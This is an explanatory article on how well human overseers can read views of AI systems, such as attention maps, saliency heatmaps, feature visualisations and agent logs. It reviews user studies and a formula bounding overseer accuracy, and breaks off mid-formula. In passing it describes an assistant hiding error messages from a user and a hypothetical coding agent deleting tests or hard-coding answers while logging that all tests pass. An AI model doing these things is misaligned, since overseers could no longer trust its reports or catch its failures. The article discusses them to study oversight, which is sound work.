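# How well human overseers can tell what a multi-level AI system is doing

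## What an overseer of a multi-level AI system can and cannot see

Human oversight of AI means that people watch an AI system at work and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task, and divides it into monitoring and intervening. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. The overseer must judge what the system is doing and may approve, correct or stop it. Doing this well requires the power to intervene and an understanding of when to do so. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

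Overseers find it hard to understand what AI systems are doing because the systems do most of their work on levels that overseers do not watch directly. These systems are hierarchical in two senses. First, a neural network computes in a stack of layers, each working on the results of the one before. A layer contains many units (single neurons or channels), and a unit's activation is how strongly it responds to an input. Second, an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running code or searching the web, can direct other agents. An orchestrator divides a task and hands out the parts to subagents, which carry them out. The two hierarchies nest, since a subagent usually runs on a language model with layers of its own. Lower-level behaviour is what the parts of either hierarchy do (units, layers, reasoning steps, subagents), as opposed to the system's final output.

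A developer can record every activation in a neural network, but nobody can read those numbers directly. Agents mostly exchange ordinary language, which anyone can read, but there may be thousands of lines of it, and some may never reach the log. In both cases the overseer works from a view, meaning whatever they get to see of the system.

| View | What the overseer sees | What the overseer wants to know |
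|---|---|---|
| Attention map | A display of how much weight a model gave to each part of its input | Which parts of the input drove the answer |
| Feature visualisation | A synthetic image made to activate one unit as strongly as possible | What the unit responds to in ordinary images |
| Text label | A short description of a feature, often one from a sparse autoencoder (a tool that re-expresses a network's activations as many features, few of them active at once) | When the feature is active, and what it does |
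| Reasoning text | The step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer | Which steps the answer depended on |
| Trace | The record of an agent system's run; a full trace holds each agent's inputs as well as its outputs | Which agent, at which step, caused the result |
| Report | The summary an agent passes up to its orchestrator or to a person | What the subagents did and found |

Researchers compute attention maps from recorded numbers, while the system itself writes the reasoning text and reports. An overseer cannot assume that either kind of view is reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that monitoring a model's internal computation can be an efficient way to detect deception but still lacks robustness and reliability. As for text, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users rate its answers without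 seeing the web pages that the model reads for them. Showing people everything is also risky, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists cognitive overload from voluminous agent output among the dangers that designers of oversight have to prevent.

### Three causes of distorted judgement

Distorted judgement is a systematic error in an overseer's belief about lower-level behaviour, meaning one that recurs in the same kind of case rather than an occasional slip. The term is plainer than "cognitive distortion", which comes from clinical psychology and is not an established technical term for mistakes about AI systems. *Cognitive Distortions, Humor Styles, and Depression* (Rnic, Dozois and Martin, 2016) uses that phrase for negative biases in thinking that may make a person vulnerable to depression. The *Turkish Version of the Cognitive Distortions Questionnaire* recounts the psychiatrist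 Aaron Beck's original list of six types, which includes overgeneralisation and personalisation. Applied to overseers, the phrase would also imply that their errors come entirely from their own thinking, when much of the fault may lie in what they are able to see.

One cause is lost information, where different lower-level behaviours produce the same view. A car's engine light comes on for both a loose fuel cap and a failing catalytic converter, and even an expert driver cannot tell from the light which one caused it. Lang and colleagues give a software example in which an assistant installs drivers on a user's machine and can hide error messages by redirecting them. The user sees the same error-free screen whether the assistant never touched the system or hid the error from a failed installation. Agent logs that record outputs but not inputs create the same problem.

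An unfaithful view gives the overseer an account of what happened, but the account is wrong. It either contains a false statement or shows something that did not drive the behaviour. For example, a man who is late because he overslept might blame heavy traffic. The traffic may really have been heavy that morning, but it is not why he was late.

An overseer can also misread a view, drawing the wrong conclusion even though the view holds the answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that measured a similar problem, though in judging images rather than the workings of an AI. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with each image shown beside a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced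 readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A random guess on the rating scale, which runs from 0 to 6, would be correct about 14% of the time. Readers saw a suggestion in both cases, so the drop combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer too much to a machine and accept its output despite evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) predicts that the risk will grow when evaluators believe the system knows more than they do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against the bias can lead overseers to discount sound output.

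In real cases, it is often hard to tell whether overseers lacked the information they needed or misjudged what they saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Perhaps the flat video made the two positions indistinguishable, or perhaps a careful viewer could have told them apart. Another camera would fix the first problem, while better instructions would fix the second. Determining which problem occurred requires knowing how well a perfect viewer would have judged the same video.

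### The best accuracy a view allows

Computer security has an answer, worked out for the question of how much a program's visible output gives away about a secret input. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, write *s* for the secret and *o* for the output, and they measure the error of an ideal guesser who knows how likely each secret is and how often each secret leads to each output. The mathematics carries over unchanged if *s* is a lower-level behaviour and *o* is a view. For each view, the ideal reader names the likeliest behaviour, and the best accuracy is the sum of the resulting probabilities over all views:

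best accuracy = Σₒ maxₛ P(s, o)

Here P(s, o) is the probability that behaviour *s* occurs and view *o* appears. Without a view, a guesser does best by always naming the most common behaviour, which gives an accuracy of maxₛ P(s). Subtracting this from the best accuracy with the view gives the accuracy the view adds, which *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls additive leakage.

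In a hypothetical example, a coding agent facing a failing test does one of four things, each in a quarter of its runs: it repairs the bug, deletes the test, hard-codes the expected answer, or gives up. The overseer sees one line of log, which shows "all tests pass" in the first three cases and "could not fix" in the fourth. Without the log, a guess is right 25% of the time. With it, the ideal reader correctly identifies the 25% of runs where the agent gives up. In the other 75%, the ideal reader must guess among three equally likely behaviours and is right a third of the time, which accounts for another 25% of all runs. The best possible accuracy is therefore 50%.

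Now suppose a real overseer scores 40%, perhaps because she answers "gave up" in only six of every ten cases where the log plainly shows it. She falls 60 points short of a perfect score, 50 because of her limited view and 10 because of misreading. Training can recover at most the 10 points lost to misreading. A log that also listed the changed files might recover much of the other 50.

The formula gives two numbers for three causes of error, and an unfaithful view can affect either number. If the agent wrote "repaired" after every run, the log wouldn't show what it had done, and the formula would count that loss against the view. If the agent instead always wrote "gave up" after a repair and "repaired" after giving up, the ideal reader, who knows the system's habits, would decode the reversal. An overseer who believed the log would be wrong every time in those cases, and the formula would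 unfairly count her errors as misreading. An experimenter therefore has to check separately whether the view is true.

For real systems, the best accuracy any reader could achieve from a log is difficult to calculate. One can run the system many times and count how often each log appears, but long logs hardly ever repeat, so the counts are uninformative. Cherubin and colleagues met the same obstacle with far simpler programs. For one system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting took about 35,000 runs to settle on the right value, while a method that uses the closeness of similar outputs took 333. No method is fastest for every system. An easier check is to measure how well actual readers do. By definition, no reader can beat the best possible accuracy, so any reader's score is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error. If people do no better than guessing from a certain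 log and a language model does much better from the same log, the log contained information that the people missed.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

The ideal reader knows how often each behaviour lies behind each view, but a real evaluator has only beliefs about this. Those beliefs affect what the system learns when developers train it on the evaluator's ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lang and colleagues write B(s | o) for the probability that an evaluator assigns to a course of events *s* after seeing *o*. The evaluator rates what she believes happened. Her expected value under that belief is G_obs, the true value is G, and her overestimation error is max(0, G_obs − G). If she takes an error-free screen as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where events fully determine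 the view. If the behaviour that such feedback favours falls short of the true optimum, it must inflate its apparent performance, give up some true value to make a good impression, or both.

Lang and Forré doubt that people hold probabilities for whole sequences of events, and instead model beliefs as the strengths of a few features. In one of their examples, the features of a piece of code are vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. A valid but vulnerable piece is (1, 0, 0, 1), and an evaluator who overlooks the vulnerability perceives (0, 0, 0, 1). If she never notices a vulnerability in anything she rates, her ratings fit a liking for vulnerabilities as well as they fit a dislike of them, and a developer could infer the wrong one. Having her rate one piece whose vulnerability she does notice removes the ambiguity, provided that the developer knows what she believes about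 every piece. This is a large assumption, and Lang and Forré relax it only in part. Both works are theory with toy examples and do not measure the beliefs of actual overseers. The 2024 analysis also assumes that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment, so it does not cover an agent that describes its own results falsely.

### Testing what people understand

Researchers usually use a forced-choice test to measure how well real overseers do. They show people a view of the system, ask which of several behaviours produced it, and count the correct answers. The percentage correct means little unless it is compared with chance, the score that guessing would give. With four options that are correct equally often, chance is 25%. On one such test with reasoning text, people scored 29%, only four points above chance. A high score can mislead when one option is correct more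 often than the others. If an agent works honestly in 95 runs out of 100, an overseer who answers "honest" every time scores 95% but detects none of the dishonest runs.

The test also needs an answer key, and asking the system for its reasons would only produce another view. Experimenters instead use a counterfactual test, in which they change or remove one part of the system or its input, keep the rest the same, and see whether the result changes. For example, they might delete one sentence from a model's reasoning text and let the model continue from there, or replace one subagent's message and rerun the task. This method has a known gap when either of two sentences would have been enough for the answer. Deleting only one changes nothing, so the key wrongly marks both as irrelevant. Language models' outputs also vary from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

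Some studies ask people to predict what the system will do next. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people predict an agent's next move on a board of 36 squares, where a random guess is right 2.8% of the time. They compared this with an earlier game that had four options. When there are many options, right-or-wrong scoring gives nearly everyone a score close to zero, so it can't distinguish people who understand the agent fairly well from people who don't understand it at all. They propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own scores for the possible moves, so that predicting its second choice counts as a near miss. Even someone who predicts every move correctly may not know why the agent makes them, because people can learn to predict regular habits just by watching.

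Overseers can be pleased with a view of a system, and sure of what it means, while doing no better than guessing when tested on it. Asking them how sure they are, or whether they found an explanation helpful, is much easier than testing them but less reliable. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) reports that overseers have repeatedly proved unable to judge their own ability to assess a machine. They can even place more confidence in less accurate models, as in a study cited by Koujalgi and colleagues, where data scientists trusted the models they had built by hand more than the more accurate ones they had produced with an automated tool. Satisfaction is also unreliable because, as *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* points out, a fluent explanation may gain credibility even when its reasoning is weak.

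## Attention maps and predicting whether a model is right

An attention map takes little extra computation to make, because the model already computes the weights to produce its answer. It also looks easy to read, since the brightest regions have the most weight. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) treats each weight as a direct sign of how much one part of the input matters compared with the rest, but the arithmetic behind the weights shows how that reading can be wrong.

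### How a model computes attention

A model splits its input into tokens, which may be words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers, or vector. From each vector it computes two more, a key and a value. Another vector, the query, represents what the model needs at that point. The calculation then runs in three steps:

1. The model scores each token by comparing the query with the token's key, for example by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products: eᵢ = q · kᵢ.
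2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: aᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ).
3. The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results: c = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.

The attention map displays the weights aᵢ. The rest of the network receives only the sum c.

Suppose a toy model judges a three-word film review, "plot was dull", and calls it favourable if the sum is positive. The query is (1, 1), the keys are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1), and each value is a single number.

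| Token | Score | Weight (shown on the map) | Value (not shown) | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| was | 1 | 0.24 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| dull | 0 | 0.09 | −4 | −0.36 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | −0.34 |

On the map, "plot" is by far the brightest word, but the verdict is unfavourable because of "dull", which has a small weight and a very large value. Nobody could work this out from the weights alone. Removing "dull" changes the sum to 0.02 and flips the verdict to favourable, whereas removing "plot" changes the sum to −1.22 and leaves the verdict unfavourable.

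Attention maps are harder to interpret when a model has more layers. A second layer attends to the first layer's outputs, which are already mixtures of the original words. If 90% of the mixture at the position of "plot" came from "dull", and a second-layer map gave "plot" a weight of 0.8, then 0.72 of the map's weight would actually come from "dull". Each layer also runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, so whoever draws the map has to pick one or average them.

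### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested how far attention weights could be trusted on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output was to small changes in the word's vector, and how much the output changed when they left the word out. The measures often agreed only weakly. They also often found very different weights that gave nearly the same answer with the rest of the model held fixed. In the toy review, weights of 0, 0.963 and 0.037 also give −0.34, but the map now highlights "was".

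Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a model might never produce these alternative weights, because the parameters that set the weights for one sentence also set them for every other sentence. They argued that a fairer test is to train a new model that makes the same predictions with different attention. They partly succeeded, but when they fed the new model's weights into a simpler network that handled each word separately, that network did worse than it did with the original weights, so the original weights contained useful information about the task. On some datasets they could give every word the same weight with little loss of accuracy, which means that attention had little to explain there.

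I think both sides were partly right, and the disagreement was largely about what counts as an explanation.

 

Jain and Wallace's result still rules out reading an attention map as a ranking of what drove a particular answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights can carry real information, but this has to be checked for each model and task. Both papers studied small recurrent networks, which are now outdated, and neither tested whether people could learn anything from the maps.

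### Predicting mistakes from a map

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) tested people in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*. Their model answered written questions about photos, a task called visual question answering. It had four layers of twelve heads, and each head computed a weight between every pair of 115 tokens, for 634,800 weights per question. The standard attention map averaged the last layer's weights on the image into a grid of 49 squares.

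Online workers predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly, and earned a bonus that grew with their accuracy. One group saw only the photo and the question, while another also saw the attention map. Five workers in each group judged each question. The paper reports 3,300 ratings without a map and 3,000 with one, rather than the number of workers. Two more groups saw a new kind of map alongside a different attention map.

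| What the workers saw | Correct overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Standard attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Attention from the most helpful head, plus error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Attention trained to match where people look, plus error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

Workers scored only about seven points above the 50% expected from a coin flip, and the standard map did not help. Even that margin overstates their ability, because the figures imply that the model was right about 54% of the time in the first two groups, so a worker who always answered "right" would have scored about 54%.

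To find out why the map didn't help, Ray and colleagues measured its relevance, meaning how closely it matched a record of where people looked when they answered the same question. Workers expected a correct answer more often when the map was more relevant, which would be a sensible way to judge a person. But the model's maps were almost equally relevant when it was right (0.32) and when it was wrong (0.31). In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a photo showed. Its map covered the truck, but it answered "pickup" when the truck was a dump truck.

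When the model was wrong, workers expected a right answer about half the time, with or without the attention map. Ray and colleagues conclude that the maps mislead people, but their averages suggest that, overall, the maps gave workers very little information about whether the model was right, since they looked much the same for right and wrong answers. The maps may still have misled workers on some questions.

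### Adding error maps

An error map highlights the parts of an image that may cause a mistake. To make one, Ray and colleagues trained a second network to predict whether the model would fail, using the image, the question, the attention weights and the scores of the possible answers. They then used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to find the image regions that pushed the second network towards predicting failure. If the error map highlights the truck, the model may have attended to the right region but misinterpreted it.

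Workers who saw error maps correctly predicted whether the model was right about 60% of the time. The paper's summary reports a 30% improvement, but the table shows a gain of about three percentage points. With the most helpful attention head, workers spotted eleven percentage points more of the model's failures than workers without a map, but recognised over four points fewer of its successes. The error maps made them more suspicious of the model as well as better informed. No group saw an error map with the standard attention map, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the error maps and how much from the new attention maps.

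The second network could predict the first one's failures with about 70% accuracy, ten points better than the workers who looked at its error maps. Showing the workers its prediction in words might well have helped them more than the maps did. The attention trained to match human gaze looked much more relevant than the standard map, but it looked almost as relevant when the model was wrong (0.54) as when it was right (0.57).

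### A broader test of trust and reliance

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), Akula and Zhu asked whether attention maps help people even when the highlighted regions do matter to the model. They chose image classification because earlier work suggested that the maps were faithful there. They randomly divided 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, none with a background in computer vision, into nine groups. Everyone studied a network's classifications of bird photos and then predicted where it would succeed or fail. One group saw no explanations, five saw different kinds of heatmap, and three saw other explanations, such as how much a concept like stripes mattered or what change to the image would have changed the answer.

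Despite the title, the heatmaps were saliency maps and did not show attention weights. The network, VGG-16, has no attention layers of the kind described above. Researchers calculate saliency maps after a network has produced its output, to estimate how much each part of the image contributed to it. Grad-CAM was one of the five methods used.

Akula and Zhu measured what share of the network's successes and what share of its failures a person predicted. Someone who always predicts success scores 100% and 0%, and any other way of guessing also gives two scores that add up to about 100%. People who saw heatmaps did not differ significantly from those who saw no explanation. People who saw concepts or counterfactual images did significantly better. The paper doesn't report the scores, and with about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit from heatmaps, so the result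 is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

These participants also gave the heatmaps low ratings for usefulness, between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other explanations. In a further test, people rated the reliability of three networks of different quality, and heatmaps again helped no more than having no explanation.

### Recent studies and medical imaging

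Recent computer-vision papers often ask people which map they prefer. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared pairs of maps and chose the one that focused more clearly on the main object. They chose the new model's map 70.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave them enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted it. Neither study tested whether people could spot the model's mistakes. The truck example suggests they may not be able to, because a map can focus on the main object even when the model's answer is wrong.

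Medical studies come closer, because they check doctors' decisions against a diagnosis. They measure whether a map improves the final decision rather than whether the doctor can predict the AI's errors, so the most useful comparison is usually between AI advice with a map and the same advice without one. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies of clinicians, 37 of which used heatmaps or similar displays. Most of these were saliency maps. Only 2 of the 101 uses of explanation methods they counted were attention maps.

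Across all types of explanation, trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. The stronger heatmap studies gave less evidence of better decisions. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps on real patients and did not change their diagnoses. Most of the studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

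Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, separated the effect of a heatmap from that of the AI's verdict. They asked 94 radiographers and students whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a pathology, first unaided, then with a heatmap, and finally with the verdict. Accuracy was 52.2% unaided, 52.8% with the heatmap and 60.6% with the verdict. Guessing at random would give 50%, and calling every examination clear would give 57.1%. The researchers deliberately used a poor AI, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When there was a pathology, accuracy fell after participants saw the heatmap, by four percentage points in the main table and by eight in the statistical analysis. A likely reason is that a heatmap highlights an area without showing whether the AI considers it diseased or healthy. Many participants also viewed the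 images on phones, which probably lowered their accuracy.

Heatmaps can also make bad advice more convincing, although the evidence on this is mixed. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes an experiment in which 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked, while others saw a more general explanation with similar past cases. According to RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, physicians who saw the area marked were 92.8% accurate when the advice was right and 23.6% accurate when it was wrong. With the general explanation, accuracy was 85.3% and 26.1%. No group saw the advice alone, so we can't tell from these figures whether either explanation was better than none. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 mammography experiment, tests this more directly. Ud Din and colleagues report that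 its 92 radiologists followed wrong suggestions no less often when they saw heatmaps, though people had designed these heatmaps by hand.

The strongest result in favour of heatmaps comes from a 2026 study by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six radiologists each read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI advice, and then with advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The heatmap session always came last, so practice may explain some of the drop, even with at least a month between sessions. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they may also have clashed with the false advice in a way they would not when the model itself is wrong. *Explainable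 active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with heatmaps, but they too always read the scans without heatmaps first.

Heatmaps are more likely to reveal errors when they look different for right and wrong answers. *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning*, a 2025 study of ultrasound images, found such a difference. The model's heatmaps focused on the inside of the lesion when it was right and often missed key features when it was wrong. The researchers could therefore warn radiologists to be careful when the heatmap focuses beyond the tumour's edge or is mostly blue. Developers can check for such a difference before recruiting participants by comparing a model's maps for answers they already know to be right or wrong. This check would not have found a clear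 difference in Ray and colleagues' standard attention maps.

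## Pictures of what single units respond to

A heatmap can show that a network used the truck in a photo, but not what it detected there. Feature visualisation addresses this by generating a synthetic image that activates one unit as strongly as possible. If the image is full of dog faces, the unit presumably detects dog faces.

Most research on these pictures has used InceptionV1, an older image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Each unit in it is a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. A channel's activation is the average activation of its neurons.

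### How researchers make the pictures

The process starts with an image x of random noise. The computer runs it through the network, records the unit's activation a(x), and calculates the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then changes all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η∇a(x)

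Here η is a small step size. After a few hundred repetitions, the unit responds strongly to the image.

Unfortunately, the image usually still looks like noise to a person. Networks are sensitive to fine patterns that mean nothing to people, and the gradient tends to lead to them. Researchers therefore regularise, which often means adding a penalty R(x) for images that look unnatural and searching for the best balance:

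x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − λR(x)]

The researcher chooses the number λ, which sets how much the penalty counts, and this choice partly determines what the overseer sees. Suppose a noisy pattern activates a unit at 12 and has a penalty of 5, while a bird-like picture activates it at 9 and has a penalty of 1. With λ = 1, the bird-like picture scores higher, 8 to 7, but with λ = 0.5, the noisy pattern does, 9.5 to 8.5.

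The best-known method comes from a 2017 article by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert. It builds the image from waves instead of pixels and gives broad waves more weight than fine ones. It also randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image while building it, so that only patterns that survive small changes remain. Other researchers use a generative model to produce the picture, which makes it look realistic, but then nobody can tell how much of it comes from the unit rather than the generator.

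In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) measured how much regularisation reduces a unit's activation. On one large network, pictures made with the 2017 recipe gave the target unit an activation of 3.22. Without the random shifts and rotations, the activation was 12.4, but the pictures looked less like real photos. The picture people recognise most easily may be far from the one that activates the unit most.

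### What a maximum leaves out

Even a perfect picture of what activates a unit most would show little about how the unit responds to everything else. Suppose images are scored from 0 to 1 for how much dog face they contain, and likewise for car wheel. One hypothetical unit's activation is 10 times the dog face score. A second unit's activation is either 10 times the dog face score or 7 times the car wheel score, whichever is larger. Both reach their maximum of 10 on a dog's face, so both get the same picture. On a photo of just a wheel, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 7.

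Even a skilled reader can't recover this information from the picture, because it isn't there. Researchers can reduce the problem by generating several images for the same unit, or by adding images that activate it as little as possible. But these images still come from the two ends of the unit's range, while most of the images a network handles in practice fall in between.

Synthetic images have one supposed advantage over photos that activate the unit. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear on dogs' faces, so a set of photos can't show which of the two the unit responds to. A synthetic image could contain eyes alone.

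### Synthetic images against real photos

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people learn anything from the pictures. Each participant saw two photos, one that activated a unit very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the strong one. To help them, the screen also showed nine images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These examples were synthetic images made with the 2017 recipe in some trials and ordinary photos in others. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

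Ten people with experience of neural networks took the first test, which covered 45 units. They scored close to 50% with no examples, 82% with synthetic images, and 92% with photos, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. With photos they were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

A second experiment gave the same ranking with 23 people, 13 of them laypeople, and so did an online repeat by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

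| Test (chance 50%) | People | Synthetic images | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lab experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second lab experiment, nine strong and nine weak examples | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Second lab experiment, one strong example | 23 | about 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat | 260 | 65% | 84% |

The score for synthetic images fell by 10 points in the second experiment and 17 online, while the score for photos was more stable. The tests used different units and different people, so the cause of the drop is unclear. Lack of expertise probably doesn't explain it, since experts and laypeople did about equally well in the second experiment. It also made little difference whether the researchers chose units at random or picked ones that looked easy to interpret.

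The questions were also about photos, which could have given photos an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people want explanations of how units behave on natural images. That seems correct for oversight, which nearly always concerns what a system does with real inputs. The researchers also chose the most extreme photos for the questions, to find out how well people could do at best. Scores would probably be lower on less extreme photos.

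Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were, and some called them exhausting to understand. Four said their first gut feeling was the most reliable guide. When the researchers looked through the trials afterwards, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. So a score of 82% doesn't mean that participants could have explained what the units detected.

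### Covering part of a photo

A person could do well on that test with only a rough idea of what activates a unit. If the strong examples are mostly furry and brown, the furry brown photo is probably the right choice, whether the unit detects fur, eyes or whole dogs. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore designed a counterfactual test, in which people predicted how a unit's activation would change when a square covered part of a photo. This test should favour synthetic images if they isolate what activates the unit.

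The instructions explained a simple trial to participants. On the left are nine synthetic images containing bird-like shapes. On the right are a photo of a bird, a dog and some water, and two copies of that photo, one with a square hiding the bird and the other with a square hiding the dog. The participant must choose the copy that the "machine" favours, meaning the one that activates the unit more. Someone who concludes from the synthetic images that the unit detects birds will choose the copy with the dog hidden, because the bird is still visible.

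The researchers made that trial by hand and meant it to be easy. For the real trials, they started with a photo that strongly activated a unit and compared every possible position of the square. They kept the two positions that left the activation lowest and highest. The square was 40% as wide as the photo, and its colour was the average of the pixels it covered.

The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the paper's first authors. The main results come from 250 crowdworkers who passed attention checks, 50 in each of five groups. Chance was again 50%, but people who saw no examples scored 60%. Those who saw synthetic images scored 67% according to the body of the paper and 68% according to its abstract. The other three groups saw photos, a mixture of photos and synthetic images, or photos blurred except for the most important patch. They scored 66% to 67%.

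All four kinds of example were significantly better than none, but did not differ significantly from each other. The synthetic images no longer did worse than photos, but showed no sign of the advantage their supporters had claimed. The experts did only one to six percentage points better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness or confusion about the task can't explain much of the result.

People can beat 50% without examples because some guesses are better than others. A square over an empty sky probably matters less than a square over an animal. To see how far such guesses would go, the researchers scored several simple strategies that ignore the examples:

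- Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63%. Three of the authors judged this by eye, and random guesses filled in for the roughly one third of trials where the answer was unclear.
- Choosing the copy in which the square covered the more uniform region also gave 63%.

The best of these strategies came within about four points of people who had studied examples of what the unit responds to. In a comparison in the appendix, the three authors would have scored about 70% by majority vote on which copy hid less of the main object, again guessing in the unclear cases. That is higher than any crowdworker group's average, though a vote among three people has an advantage over one person's answer.

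The averages also hide large differences between units. People did very well on one unit in a late layer, which seemed to detect something yellow and black, but did worse than guessing on another in an early layer. They also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. An overseer who sees a few clear pictures in a paper or demonstration could easily overestimate how well the method works on the rest of the network.

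### Larger models and harder questions

Networks have grown much larger since InceptionV1, and there were reasons to hope this would make their units easier to understand. A network with more units might not need to use one unit for several unrelated features. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on similar features.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, checked this with nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. The researchers returned to the simpler test with two different photos and recruited more than 1,900 crowdworkers, who gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. About 76,000 answers passed the quality checks.

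With photos as examples, people scored around 80% on every network, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Synthetic images helped less than photos wherever the researchers compared the two. They helped more on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes designed to fool it, but still less than photos.

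The researchers then made the questions harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme photos with ones from around the 99th percentile of activation, which still activate the unit more than nearly all others do. The examples stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply when the examples were photos and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images. Units that were easy to read in the first version were not reliably easy in the second.

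This could mean that people had learned what a unit does at its maximum and little else, or that the harder questions were unfair. If a unit responded to one thing at its highest activations and to something else just below them, examples of the first could not help with questions about the second. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the units' activations, which might have pointed to such a split, and found a single smooth distribution. That makes a sudden switch less likely, though the hypothetical dog-and-wheel unit could have a smooth distribution too. Either way, an overseer using these pictures on ordinary inputs would have the same difficulty.

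Testing people is also expensive. The researchers estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards. They published their data hoping others would find a way to predict automatically which units people can understand. Their first two attempts failed, because whether people could understand a unit did not clearly depend on the size of the image area it responded to or on how often it was active.

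### More natural-looking pictures

The weak results for synthetic images might reflect a poor method of generating them rather than a flaw in the idea of using them. The 2017 method was tuned for GoogLeNet, and on newer networks it often produces images full of fine, meaningless detail. Fel and colleagues developed an alternative called magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO).

MACO also treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. People recognise objects mainly from the phases. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes r at their average over a large set of real photos and adjusts only the phases φ:

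x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

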